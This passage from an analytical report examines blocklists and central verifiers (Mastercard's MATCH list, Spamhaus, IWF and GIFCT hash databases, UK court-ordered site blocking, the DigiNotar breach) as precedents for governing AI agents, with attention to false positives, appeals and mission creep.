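An acquirer that decides to end its relationship with a merchant must add it to Mastercard's list of terminated merchants within five days if it has reason to believe that one of Mastercard's grounds for listing applies. It does not need a court finding. The grounds include illegal transactions and breaches of Mastercard's standards, but also insolvency and identity theft. In identity theft cases, the entry may name a person who doesn't know that someone used their details to open an account.

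All acquirers must check MATCH before signing a merchant. They may still accept a listed merchant, so MATCH is formally a warning list, not a ban. But an acquirer that does so has been warned, and will be responsible for what the merchant does.

Entries can name up to five of a merchant's owners, and searches find names that sound alike as well as exact matches. This makes it harder for a dishonest owner to start again under a new company name. A list of expelled agents that recorded only keys or web addresses would be much easier to evade. Listing the agents' owners would solve this, but a mistaken entry could then affect every business they ran.

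The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that entries on the MATCH list last five years and that there are very few grounds for early removal. The usual ground is that the acquirer added the merchant by mistake, but a merchant listed for poor data security can also get off the list by fixing the problem. Normally only the acquirer that made an entry can remove it, according to PayCompass, which sells payment services. Designerly's *How to Get off the MATCH List (And Avoid Being Blacklisted Again)* adds that in data security cases the merchant can apply for removal if the acquirer will not.

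A wrongly listed merchant can find out which acquirer listed it and why, and can write to that acquirer without hiring a lawyer. The acquirer must answer questions about the entry within seven days and a removal request within 30, but it can refuse to remove the entry. Mastercard can ask to see the reply and can penalise an acquirer that leaves false information uncorrected. It also forbids acquirers from using the threat of a listing to collect minor debts. But it can also penalise an acquirer for failing to list a merchant, so an acquirer with doubts may find it safer to list the merchant.

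If the acquirer refuses to remove the entry, the merchant can look for another acquirer willing to take it on, go to court or wait out the five years. Few small businesses could go that long without card payments. The wait is about 600 times as long as the three days in the harm model's example of an honest agent blocked by mistake.

The Green Sheet describes an acquirer that listed a well-known merchant for fraud during a public controversy, although it had found no fraud or other illegal activity. The acquirer eventually admitted that it had dropped the merchant purely to protect its own reputation, and withdrew the entry. Until then, any other acquirer that checked the list would have seen an accusation of fraud.

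## Spamhaus and shared lists of abusive senders

Mastercard's rules require acquirers to check MATCH, but nobody is obliged to use email's shared lists of unwanted senders. Some of the best known come from Spamhaus, a non-profit founded in 1998 that tracks spammers and other online criminals. It publishes the internet addresses of machines it considers abusive, and many mail servers check its lists before accepting a message.

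### How a mail server uses a blocklist

These lists run on DNS, the internet's lookup system for domain names. ZyTrax's *DNSBL (DNS Black List)* and Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, describe how a lookup works:

1. A sending server connects to a receiving server, which sees the sender's IP address, say 192.0.2.99.
2. The receiving server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of the blocklist, which gives something like 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
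3. It looks up that name in DNS. If the address is not on the list, the lookup finds nothing. If it is, the answer is usually 127.0.0.2, which is only a code meaning "listed". The list can also supply a short text giving the reason.
4. The receiving server applies its own rule. It may refuse the message and send the reason back in an error notice, or count the listing as one of several signs of spam.

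Spamhaus' listings and corrections take effect quickly. Spamhaus rebuilds its main list, the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL), every five minutes and serves it from more than 80 public servers, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. By contrast, a website using Web Bot Auth may keep accepting a deleted key for a day.

### Who does the blocking?

Spamhaus only publishes a list, and the operator of each receiving server decides what to do with it. A US appeals court accepted this description in a lawsuit against Spamhaus, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*. Hamilton (2011) wrote for the court that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email". Spamhaus gave the list away online without recording who used it.

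The distinction matters less when most receivers use the same list. Spamhaus said in *Dutch ISP Attempts False Police Report* (2011) that almost three-quarters of internet networks used the SBL. In 2013 it said that its data protected over 1.7 billion mailboxes, and it now says "billions". These are Spamhaus' own figures, and it has a commercial partner that sells heavy users access to its data. The best outside indication of its reach comes from the Austrian domain registry, which found in 2007, after Spamhaus listed it, that most of its email no longer arrived.

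Any mail server operator can make an exception for a sender they trust, so operators keep control over the mail they accept. This doesn't help a listed sender much, because it would have to persuade thousands of operators one at a time, without knowing which of them use the list. The people expecting its messages usually have no say either, since their email provider chose the list.

Spamhaus has also spoken as if it controlled access to its users. In a 2011 dispute, its director, Steve Linford, told a network owner that anyone who wanted to send mail to SBL users "must ensure your network respects our policies on spam/abuse". The network owner had good reason to take this as a condition for reaching those users.

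### Getting onto the list and off it

Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, regardless of what a message says or whether it is legal, which keeps the organisation out of arguments about content. The SBL covers much more than spam, including addresses that host phishing sites (fake login pages that steal passwords), machines that control networks of hijacked computers, and companies that knowingly provide services to spammers. Spamhaus lists an address if it thinks the address is used by abusers or available to them, so an address can be on the list without ever having sent an email.

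When Spamhaus lists an address, it emails the network or hosting company responsible. Only that company can ask for removal. Someone who runs a mail server on a rented machine has to fix the problem, convince the hosting company that it is fixed, and wait for the company to write to Spamhaus. Removal is free but is the "sole decision" of Spamhaus. Spamhaus also keeps a separate list of addresses that shouldn't normally send mail directly. An administrator can remove an address from that list in about 15 minutes without asking anyone.

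If a network ignores its listings, Spamhaus may escalate by listing more of the network's addresses, up to all of them. These can include the network's own mail servers and the addresses of customers who have done nothing wrong. In a talk about Spamhaus's work, Stith (2024) called escalation a "last resort" that Spamhaus uses very rarely, when a network fails to fix a problem, lies about it, refuses to act or does not reply. Spamhaus can also issue an informational listing, which warns a network without causing any mail to be refused.

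Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) summarised guidance that list operators should publish their criteria, respond quickly to removal requests and not charge for removal. Spamhaus publishes its criteria and doesn't charge for removal, but its response times have varied, as the following cases show.

### e360 and the three-dollar judgment

e360 Insight was an email marketing company in Illinois owned by David Linhardt. In December 2003 Spamhaus added both to its Register of Known Spam Operations, which covered senders that at least three internet providers had thrown off for breaking their terms. e360 said that no provider had ever excluded it, and sued in 2006.

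When e360 sued over being listed, Spamhaus, a British organisation, filed a defence and then told its lawyer to withdraw it. At the hearing, the judge asked, "Do they want to lose?" (Ripple 2007, *E360 INSIGHT v. the Spamhaus Project*). The judge ruled for e360 by default, without examining whether the listing was justified. The award shrank over the next five years.

| Date | Stage | Award | Basis |
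|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Default judgment | $11,715,000 | Linhardt's own estimate, which nobody had contested |
| 2007 | First appeal | Cancelled | The estimate did not establish the losses with reasonable certainty |
| June 2010 | Trial on damages | $27,002 | One month's revenue from three customers, plus $1 for each of two other claims |
| September 2011 | Second appeal | $3 | e360 had shown lost revenue but not lost profit |

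Spamhaus (2011) called the result a victory and blamed the default on a mistake by its first law firm. It said that e360 had hidden behind shell companies and sent much of its spam through hijacked computers. But Spamhaus formally lost the case, and the three-dollar award does not show whether its evidence was good. The award fell that low because e360 missed deadlines and kept changing its claim, which rose from $11.7 million to $135 million, then fell to $30 million by the end of the trial.

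An honest company would also have found its losses hard to prove. e360 wanted Spamhaus to identify the people behind the listing, who might have known which providers used the list and how much mail those providers had blocked. Hamilton thought it very unlikely that anyone at Spamhaus knew. Because Spamhaus made the list and the providers did the blocking, nobody had a full record of the harm.

While the default judgment was in force, e360 also asked the court to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended. Mail servers look up addresses under that name, so a suspension would probably have disabled the blocklist for everyone. CircleID's *ICANN Issues a Statement on the Spamhaus Case* (2006) reports that ICANN, which coordinates domain names, said it had neither the ability nor the authority to suspend the name. Judge Kocoras refused the request in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (2006).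 He noted that ICANN and the registrar were not parties to the case, and that a suspension would stop all of Spamhaus's lawful activity as well as the conduct he had prohibited.

On the first appeal, the court also cancelled an order barring Spamhaus from listing e360 again without clear and convincing evidence that e360 had broken US law. Spamhaus listed senders for breaking providers' terms, and Ripple saw no basis for imposing a different standard. He added that permanent orders against speech raise sensitive constitutional questions. A US court may therefore be more willing to award damages for a false listing than to tell a list's operator which senders to include.

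### The Austrian registry, 2007

In spring 2007 a criminal gang called Rock Phish was registering Austrian (.at) domain names for websites that imitated banks. The Register's *Austrian domain registrar 'aids' phishers* (2007) reported that the gang had used 69 such names since 17 April. Spamhaus and other investigators asked nic.at, which runs the .at registry, to withdraw the names.

The registry, nic.at, refused. In *„Phishing Domains“ and nic.at*, a presentation for the registry, Wein explained that Austria's Supreme Court had ruled that nic.at was not responsible for the content of websites. Wein added that some phishing pages might be on hacked sites with innocent owners, and that nic.at did not want to become an "Internet Police". The registry offered to withdraw a name if someone proved that the owner's details were false. It suggested to one investigator that an undeliverable registered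 letter might be enough proof, if he paid for the letter.

On 13 June Spamhaus listed a block of 256 addresses belonging to the registry nic.at. Weimer (2007) copied the listing to a German mailing list in *Richtlinien gegen Phishing-Domains*. In the listing, Spamhaus accused the registry of "knowingly providing services to spammers" and gave six examples of phishing domains that were still active, one of them nearly eight weeks after Spamhaus first saw it. Waiting for a letter to come back would have let the fraud continue. Weimer explained that the gang ran its sites on hijacked machines and kept moving them, so the registry was one of the few places where anyone could stop the gang.

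But nic.at had not sent any spam. *Blocklists & Politics* (Carothers, 2007) published a reader's account from Vienna that described the listing as an attempt to force the registry to act. Most of nic.at's mail to domain owners and registrars stopped arriving. Mail server operators who had adopted the list to keep out spam had unintentionally become involved in a dispute over how Austria should run its domain names.

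By 21 June Spamhaus had replaced the listing with a symbolic one that blocked no mail. The two sides disagree about what happened in between. Spamhaus' *Ongoing abuse problems at Nic.at and DENIC* (2015) says nic.at reported suspending the domains on the day of the listing. Wein says that the listing ended after other registries helped nic.at make contact and a British lawyer demanded its removal, and that the board then decided to keep its policy. The Register found that some of the domains had become unavailable but could not tell who was responsible.

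The registry made some concessions, setting up an address for abuse reports and agreeing to inform registrars and to pass hidden owner details to people who reported phishing. But eight years later Spamhaus complained that criminals were using .at names again, this time to control hijacked computers, and that nic.at still refused to suspend the names. The listing may have sped up the removal of one gang's domains, but it did not change the rule that Spamhaus objected to.

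### CyberBunker and the attack of 2013

Spamhaus used the same kind of pressure in 2011 against CyberBunker, a hosting business also known as CB3ROB. Spamhaus accused CyberBunker of serving spammers, phishers and sellers of counterfeit goods, and said the company had announced that it would not drop customers over spam listings. A2B Internet, a small Dutch provider, supplied part of CyberBunker's internet connection through another company.

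In June 2011 Spamhaus listed a single address on one of A2B's routers. On 6 October it expanded the listing to a range of 2,048 addresses. Bais (2012), the provider's owner, wrote in *The Spamhaus story* that customers in that range could no longer send email, though none of them had anything to do with spam. He said he had offered to cut off the one website that prompted the escalation, but Spamhaus told him this was not enough. According to Spamhaus, A2B had ignored several notices since June. Bais replied that he had asked twice for more information within a day of the first listing and received one unhelpful answer.

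Virus Bulletin's *Dutch ISP sues Spamhaus for 'extortion'* (2011) reported that A2B gave in after about 24 hours. Spamhaus then removed the listing. The measure had little effect on CyberBunker, which had other connections and stayed online. A2B's customers lost their email for a day because Spamhaus wanted to put pressure on CyberBunker, a company most of them had probably never heard of.

Bais complained to the Dutch police, arguing that Spamhaus was acting as "judge and executioner". The police's high-tech crime unit had long worked with Spamhaus, whose staff met the unit's officers at a conference that same week and gave them files on A2B. Such cooperation helps against criminals, but it would have given a listed company reason to doubt that it would get a neutral hearing.

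Spamhaus continued to press CyberBunker's other providers. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that, according to Spamhaus, the providers disconnected CyberBunker one by one, and the attack on Spamhaus began hours after the last of them had done so. *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet* (Prince, 2013) reports that Spamhaus asked Cloudflare for protection on 18 March, when the flood of traffic was about 10 gigabits per second. It reached 90 the next day and 120 on 22 March. When this failed to take the website down, the attackers turned to the networks that supplied Cloudflare and to the exchanges where networks connect, including those in London and Amsterdam. The operator of one large network told Cloudflare that it had seen more than 300 gigabits per second.

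Prince wrote that congestion in Europe would have affected hundreds of millions of people. His account may be exaggerated, since his company sells protection against such attacks and he later corrected a sentence about the damage in London. But a Dutch court found that the attacks had put the functioning of the internet at risk, according to The Hacker News (2016). The court sentenced Sven Olaf Kamphuis, who had acted as CyberBunker's spokesman, to 240 days in jail and suspended all but the 55 days he had already served.

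"Nobody ever deputized Spamhaus" to decide what goes on the internet, Kamphuis told the New York Times, as quoted by TheBlaze (2013). Others shared his complaint. The attack was a crime whether or not he was right, and it disrupted many people who had no part in the dispute. A2B had accused Spamhaus of the same thing.

The attackers disrupted Spamhaus's website and mail, but Spamhaus says it kept distributing its blocklist data throughout. A smaller organisation with fewer servers or without Cloudflare's help might have gone offline. Anyone who publishes a list that costs criminals money can expect similar attacks, and the expense of withstanding them favours a few large lists over many small ones.

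### Mistaken listings

Spamhaus says that the SBL has "extremely low false positives" but gives no figure, and any figure would depend on what counts as an error. The listing of A2B's 2,048 addresses was correct under Spamhaus's policy, which allows it to list a network that supports abusers, but it was a false positive for the customers in that range.

Spamhaus made the same plain mistake twice in Latvia. In June 2010 it wanted to pressure the company that connected Microlines, a small provider, to the internet, because a Microlines customer was allegedly controlling hijacked computers. Spamhaus looked up the company's address for abuse reports and listed the mail servers for that address's domain. But the domain and the servers belonged to a University of Latvia institute, which handled the reports under contract. Universities, government bodies and thousands of other users relied on the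 same servers.

CERT NIC.LV, the security team at Latvia's domain registry, published the emails. The team told Spamhaus about the mistake within about 70 minutes of the notice. Spamhaus checked and replied that the listing "seems correct", then removed it after a second explanation. On 13 July, Spamhaus listed the same servers again, this time as part of a block of 256 addresses. The team complained at 8:59, and the listing ended at about 19:45. By the team's account, Spamhaus never admitted the error or apologised.

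The false block lasted eleven hours, which is short compared with five years on MATCH. It ended that quickly because a technically expert team had the routing records and kept writing. The company that Spamhaus had meant to list, and soon did, asked the team where it could appeal. The team had to answer that no appeals body existed, and it called for an independent adjudicator.

### What would change with AI agents

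Some of Spamhaus's methods would work well for agents. A list of agents could separate warnings from listings that recommend a block, give a reason for each entry and correct mistakes within minutes. Websites could also restrict some actions before blocking an agent entirely. One web server add-on checks visitors against the SBL, and Spamhaus notes that by default it mainly refuses requests that send data and still lets people read pages. A shop could let a suspect agent look at prices but not place orders.

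Email also has a fairly neutral test for abuse, which is whether a message was bulk and unsolicited, regardless of its content. Agents have no equally simple test. Ten thousand page requests could come from a price comparison, an academic study or preparations for a fraud, so a list's operator would have to judge the agent's purpose.

A false block also does more damage when it stops an agent than when it stops an email. A person whose email bounces normally gets an error message and can resend it from another account or call instead. An agent may be partway through a task when a site blocks it. If it has paid for a flight and then can't book the hotel, its user may not find out until later and may be unable to cancel the flight. Mail servers can reduce errors by combining several lists and other evidence into a score. Websites could do the same for agents, but only if independent lists exist.

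The biggest difference is how many people share one identity. Spamhaus already warns websites against using some of its other lists to refuse visitors. An address on its list of hijacked machines may since have passed to someone else, so the site would probably turn away the wrong person. Agents make this problem worse, because unrelated operators may share a cloud provider's addresses. Listing an agent's key instead of its address would avoid blocking those operators, but it would still block the agent's other users.

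Narrower entries would protect those users, but a malicious operator could escape them more easily. Offenders would soon return under new identities and suppliers would be slow to act, which is the problem that led Spamhaus to escalate. The keeper of an agent list would then be tempted to list the hosting company or the whole operator. A2B's customers could have moved their mail to another provider, but if most large websites used the same agent list, a listed operator's users would have to give up the agent.

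## How child-abuse filtering systems were extended to terrorism and copyright

Spamhaus widened its listings to pressure networks that tolerated spammers, but it was still trying to stop online abuse. Other blocking systems have been put to new purposes. In 2011 an English court ordered BT, the country's largest internet provider, to block a film piracy site using a filter BT had built to block child sexual abuse images. From 2016 the largest online platforms adapted a method for recognising such images so that it could detect terrorist propaganda.

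### How image matching works

A hash is a short string of digits that software computes from a file and that serves as the file's fingerprint. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different fingerprint, so a list of known pictures would be easy to evade. Perceptual hashing gives similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints. A simple version works like this:

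1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 squares and removes the colour.
2. It calculates the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a fingerprint of 64 digits.
4. It compares this with every fingerprint on a list and reports a match if only a few digits differ.

Resizing the picture or adding a small logo changes few of the digits. Companies can share the list without sending each other the pictures, and 64 digits hold far too little information to recreate one.

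Allowing more digits to differ catches more edited copies, but also more innocent pictures. Suppose that unrelated pictures had random fingerprints, and that a platform checked each upload against a list of 2.3 million fingerprints. If it allowed five digits to differ, about one innocent upload in a million would match something on the list. If it allowed ten, one in 44 would. Real systems use longer fingerprints and real pictures aren't random, but the same tradeoff applies, so somebody has to look at the matches. A match also doesn't show why a person posted the picture.

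### Why the child-abuse lists won acceptance

Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing tool, in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016, according to *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020), an essay on cooperation between platforms. Non-profit organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain compile the lists of hashes.

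People decide what goes on the IWF's list. Its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 and graded each one by eye, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* says that a separate team of five, under a different director, checks their decisions.

Such images are harmful in any context, so a reviewer only has to judge the picture, not who posted it or why. Douek attributes the wide acceptance of these lists to the severity of the harm, the narrowness of the category and near-universal agreement about both. But oversight was imperfect even here, and she cites a 2013 human rights audit that found the IWF's appeals process and the independence of its inspections "insufficiently robust".

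### Cleanfeed and the blocked Wikipedia page

The IWF also compiles a list of web addresses where such images appear, and sends it to internet providers in encrypted form. In 2004, BT launched Cleanfeed to block these addresses. Mr Justice Arnold described how it works in the High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014), a later case about counterfeit goods. Cleanfeed first checks whether a customer is contacting an IP address that hosts anything on the list. If so, it diverts the request to a second stage, which blocks the request only if the exact page is listed, so the rest of the site stays available.

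On 5 December 2008 the IWF added to its blocklist a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 Scorpions album whose original cover showed a naked child. Wikipedia's record of the episode, *Administrators' noticeboard/2008 IWF action*, estimates that the resulting blocks affected 95 per cent of Britain's residential internet users.

The two-stage design unexpectedly stopped most British users from editing any Wikipedia article. Because a Wikipedia page was on the list, providers sent their customers' visits to the site through a few proxy servers, and huge numbers of people appeared to share a handful of addresses. Wikipedia stops vandals by blocking their addresses, so it could no longer block a vandal without also blocking everyone else using the same address.

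Wikipedia complained, and the IWF reviewed its decision. The appeal confirmed that the image was potentially illegal (MarkJ, 2008, *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block*). By 9 December the IWF had still removed the page from its blacklist, because the image had been widely available for so long (York, 2008, *IWF Removes Wikipedia Blacklisting in UK*). Douek calls the listing a mistake, but the IWF never withdrew its view that the image was potentially illegal. It concluded that the block had done more harm than good and admitted that its efforts had had "the opposite effect" to the one intended (IT PRO, 2008, *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist*).

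The mistake affected one of the world's best-known websites and lasted about four days. Few people would have noticed the same mistake on an obscure site.

### Newzbin2: a court redirects the filter

Newzbin was a paid service that helped people find pirated films. In March 2010 six Hollywood studios won a copyright case against it, and it soon shut down. An almost identical service, Newzbin2, then appeared at the same web address, run by unknown operators outside the UK. The studios could not realistically sue them, so they asked the High Court to make BT block the site.

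They relied on section 97A of the UK's copyright act, which lets a court issue an order against a service provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright. Parliament had added the section in 2003, a year before Cleanfeed existed, but nobody had used it successfully against an internet provider. Arnold granted the order on 28 July 2011. *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) sets out BT's objections and the judge's answers.

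| BT's objection | Arnold's answer |
|---|---|
| Customers infringed copyright with Newzbin2, not with BT's service | European case law already treated internet providers as intermediaries in such infringement |
| BT did not know of particular infringements by particular people | It knew that its customers were using the site to infringe on a large scale |
| The order would make BT monitor its customers generally | Blocking one named site is a specific and limited duty |
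| The law did not provide for this restriction on free expression | The order was a foreseeable use of section 97A |
| The studios had no legal interest in 30 per cent of the site's content | The block would benefit other copyright owners too |
| A flood of similar requests would follow | Cost and effort would limit claimants to the worst offenders |
| Users could get round the block | It would be justified even if it stopped only a minority |

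A case digest, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, summarises the court's view that BT had "proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems" and could not now claim to be unable to block Newzbin. The final order of October 2011, reproduced in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), gave BT 14 days to comply and stated that using Cleanfeed would be enough. It also let the studios add new addresses for the site by writing to BT, without returning to court each time.

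Providers stopped opposing copyright blocks after this, and judges granted most of them without a hearing. In the Cartier case of 2014, the owners of three luxury brands asked the court to order blocks on six sites selling counterfeit goods. Trade marks had no equivalent of section 97A, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to issue an injunction when it is "just and convenient". He reasoned that one more block would cost the providers little because they had already paid for much of the technology, in particular to enforce the IWF's list and to offer parental controls.

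The orders also caused some legitimate sites to be blocked. In August 2013, BT and Virgin blocked an IP address at the request of football's Premier League, which was pursuing a pirate streaming site. The website of the *Radio Times*, a listings magazine, was at the same address, so BT and Virgin customers couldn't reach it for four days. That December, Sky accidentally blocked the image-sharing site Imgur.

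BT had warned of a flood of requests, and Arnold found in 2014 that none had come. But he was concerned that the brands' owner had already confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites and had not explained why it chose these six. According to vLex's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corpn v Newzbin Ltd*, a collection of commentary, UK courts had blocked more than 500 sites by the time the Supreme Court ruled on who should pay for the blocks. That was a large number for a filter meant for child abuse images, but far fewer than copyright and trade mark owners could have named. By 2023 the blocks extended to live sport. Sky, one of the providers ordered to block sites in 2014, was now seeking an order itself, and the providers did not appear in court to oppose it (Thomson Reuters' *Sky UK Ltd v British Telecommunications Plc* (2023)).

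### The terrorism database

In mid-2016 social media companies were reluctant to share a database of terrorist images. Douek reports that one executive predicted governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of it. But after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators were threatening to regulate companies that did not act voluntarily. On 5 December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes. The Jakarta Post's *Tech companies move to target terrorist propaganda online* (2016) reported that the companies also hoped to head off new US legislation.

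The joint announcement, Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, limited the database to the "most extreme and egregious" images and videos that the companies had already removed. Companies would not remove matches automatically, because each would apply its own rules. In June 2017 the same four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the database (Microsoft (2017)).

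GIFCT (2025) describes how the criteria for its database have widened. At first the database covered only images and videos from groups and people on a United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIS. In March 2019 a gunman who was not on the list livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, so GIFCT extended the criteria to attackers who film their own violence. After a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. It now classifies most entries by the behaviour they show.

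The change after Christchurch fixed a gap. When another gunman livestreamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, that October, observers credited GIFCT's new capacity with stopping the video from going viral, though Douek notes that outsiders couldn't verify this. But the new test covers attacks that aren't terrorism, because any act of "mass violence" now qualifies. GIFCT has created labels for footage of shootings at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and at a school in Perry, Iowa.

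At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items (330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts). Among the hashes with a behavioural label, 76 per cent were for "glorification of terrorist acts", the category that depends most on interpretation, and 2 per cent were for imminent, credible threats.

GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024, and about two dozen of them were using the database or preparing to. Seven more companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

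Only members can see the database. They can record whether they agree with an entry, but had done so for only about 2 per cent of hashes by the end of 2024. Nearly all of this feedback was positive, but it is weak evidence about the other 98 per cent. In 2024 researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium, led an outside review of how members used the database and how well it worked. GIFCT's account of the review doesn't mention any check of individual entries. Checking them would be difficult because companies delete the original pictures once their retention periods end, and nobody can tell from a hash alone whether the listing was right.

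### Why terrorist content is harder to define

Brian Fishman, then Facebook's head of counterterrorism, said terrorist material differs from child abuse images mainly because academics, journalists and activists can have good reasons to share it. The same propaganda video can be recruitment material when one account posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does. Reviewers therefore need to know the context, which a hash does not contain.

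Douek gives two examples of what can go wrong. YouTube deleted more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses in Syria. In April 2019 a French police unit told the Internet Archive to remove over 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The addresses included a page of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, a collection of Grateful Dead recordings and a page of broadcasts from the US public affairs channel C-SPAN.

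Neither error is known to have come from GIFCT's database. YouTube made its own decisions about the Syrian videos, and the French request went to a single website. But both errors show how often people and software misjudge this kind of material, and a shared database could repeat one mistake on many platforms.

### Content cartels

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material or users without adequate oversight. She argues that joint action makes it harder to tell who made a decision and to challenge it. It also makes a doubtful decision look better founded, because several companies removing the same post appear to have reached the same conclusion independently. In practice, the largest companies set the standard, because small ones can't afford to review every match.

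Douek wants platforms to keep cooperating. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with ISIS supporters, and he couldn't read their Arabic posts. He could have removed all Arabic content, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. Douek therefore proposes independent audits and a central remedy, so that a person who wins an appeal on one platform doesn't have to repeat it on the others. She also criticises GIFCT for presenting the number of hashes it has added as a sign of success, which rewards adding entries but not checking them.

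GIFCT's stated position partly answers this, although it was not written as a reply to her. GIFCT says that an entry triggers no automatic action, that it holds no original pictures or user data, and that each member decides what to do with a match. It is now an independent non-profit with an outside advisory committee, and its labels give members a reason for each listing. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube made up its board in 2024, and members have since elected Discord and Twitch to join them.

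GIFCT still lacks the central remedy, which is to remove a hash when a user wins an appeal. Its reasons for removal include a review by the company that added the hash and feedback from another member. Independent decisions by members are a real safeguard at a company like Google, which can employ reviewers who read Arabic, but they protect users much less on a site with one employee.

### How one use leads to the next

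The Newzbin2 case shows how having a filter for one purpose can lead a court to order its use for another. Courts weigh the benefit of a block against its cost to the provider. BT had spent at least £100,000 buying Cleanfeed, but estimated in 2011 that blocking one more site would cost £5,000, plus £100 for each later update. If a block were worth £20,000 to a film studio, a court that considered only these sums would refuse to make BT buy the filter, but would order BT to use one it already had.

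But the capacity to block sites was not enough by itself. Cleanfeed ran for seven years before anyone used it against piracy, and the studios needed section 97A as well as the filter. The low cost of reusing a filter also doesn't explain every provider's choice. TalkTalk kept its child-abuse filter for that purpose alone, and Sky spent a six-figure sum on a separate system for copyright orders. After the first case, the precedent probably mattered more than the money saved by reusing a filter.

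Governments could promote the terrorism database by pointing to a working example and threatening to legislate if companies did not copy it. No court ordered the database, and it did not reuse the child-abuse lists. It had less supervision than the copyright blocks, for which a judge heard objections, published his reasons and let the operators of blocked sites apply to change the order. The copyright blocks also received more judicial scrutiny than the IWF's original list, so oversight does not always weaken when a system is put to a new use.

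Some extensions have failed. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with hashes of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand that Apple search for political images too. Apple said it would refuse to do so, but it postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. Apple never launched the system, so no court could order the company to redirect it.

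The UK government also dropped a plan for new website-blocking powers on 3 August 2011, after the regulator Ofcom found that users could get round every blocking method. The decision changed little, because Arnold had shown six days earlier that courts could already order the same blocks.

In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled that trade mark owners must pay internet providers' costs of carrying out blocking orders. This made expanding the blocking more expensive for claimants, who now have to decide whether blocking each site is worth the money.

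### What would make an agent blocklist spread

A blocklist for AI agents would have one of these risk factors from the start, because it could block a reporter's agent as easily as a scammer's. Farid similarly called his own invention "agnostic" about what it searches for.

The wording of the first category would strongly affect how easily the list could grow. If the category were "agents that have used stolen credentials," a reviewer could check the evidence for each entry. A category like "harmful agents" would let the list grow without anyone announcing a new purpose, much as "glorification" does in GIFCT's database. Limits in the list-keeper's mandate could help, but only if they are worded as precisely as the first example.

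Another warning sign would be if blocking an agent took little work or money. Adding an agent to an existing list would take seconds, far less than the work BT had to do for each website. If the list-keeper also paid to investigate and correct errors, companies could request blocks on their competitors' agents almost for free. A fee for each request would discourage this, but it would also discourage small victims with genuine complaints.

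The risk would be greatest with a large company that had publicly demonstrated fast, precise blocking, since it could no longer tell a court or minister that a block was impractical. It would also have little reason to resist, because the agent's operator would suffer most of the harm. British internet providers stopped contesting copyright blocks after losing one case, even though their own customers were losing access to the sites. They did contest the trade mark blocks in the Cartier case, partly because they feared the cost of many more orders.

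A list-keeper could make such growth visible by publishing how many agents it blocked for each reason, who requested the blocks and how many it later reversed. If credential theft made up nine tenths of new entries one year and a third the next, outsiders could ask what had changed, even if the names on the list stayed secret.

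## When a single authority fails: DigiNotar and the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

In the cases so far, somebody decided to refuse a website, a seller or a file. A central verifier can also do great harm without making any such decision. An intruder can take it over and use it to vouch for impostors, as happened at the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011. It can also malfunction and block everyone, as parts of Cloudflare's network did for several hours in November 2025.

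### DigiNotar, 2011

A certificate authority issues digital certificates, each tying a public key to a website's name. A browser that trusts the authority accepts any site that presents one of its certificates and holds the matching private key. DigiNotar was one of many such authorities, any of which could issue a certificate for any site, including Google's.

DigiNotar hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate the break-in. According to *Black Tulip*, the firm's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when an automatic test that had stopped working came back into use and showed that the certificates issued did not match the company's office records.

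DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found but did not tell the public. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists batches of 128, 129 and 75 certificates revoked between 19 and 27 July, and one more certificate, for Google, revoked on 29 July. Fox-IT eventually counted 531 false certificates. It could not rule out others, because the intruder had administrator rights on all eight certificate servers and had tampered with the logs stored on them.

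DigiNotar had missed another certificate for Google's sites. In August, attackers used it to intercept traffic in Iran. False answers to browsers' address lookups probably sent people who tried to reach Gmail to the attackers' machines, and the certificate made the browsers accept those machines as Google's. Browsers at 298,140 IP addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, checked the certificate's validity with DigiNotar's status server. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several can share an address and some older browsers never made this check.

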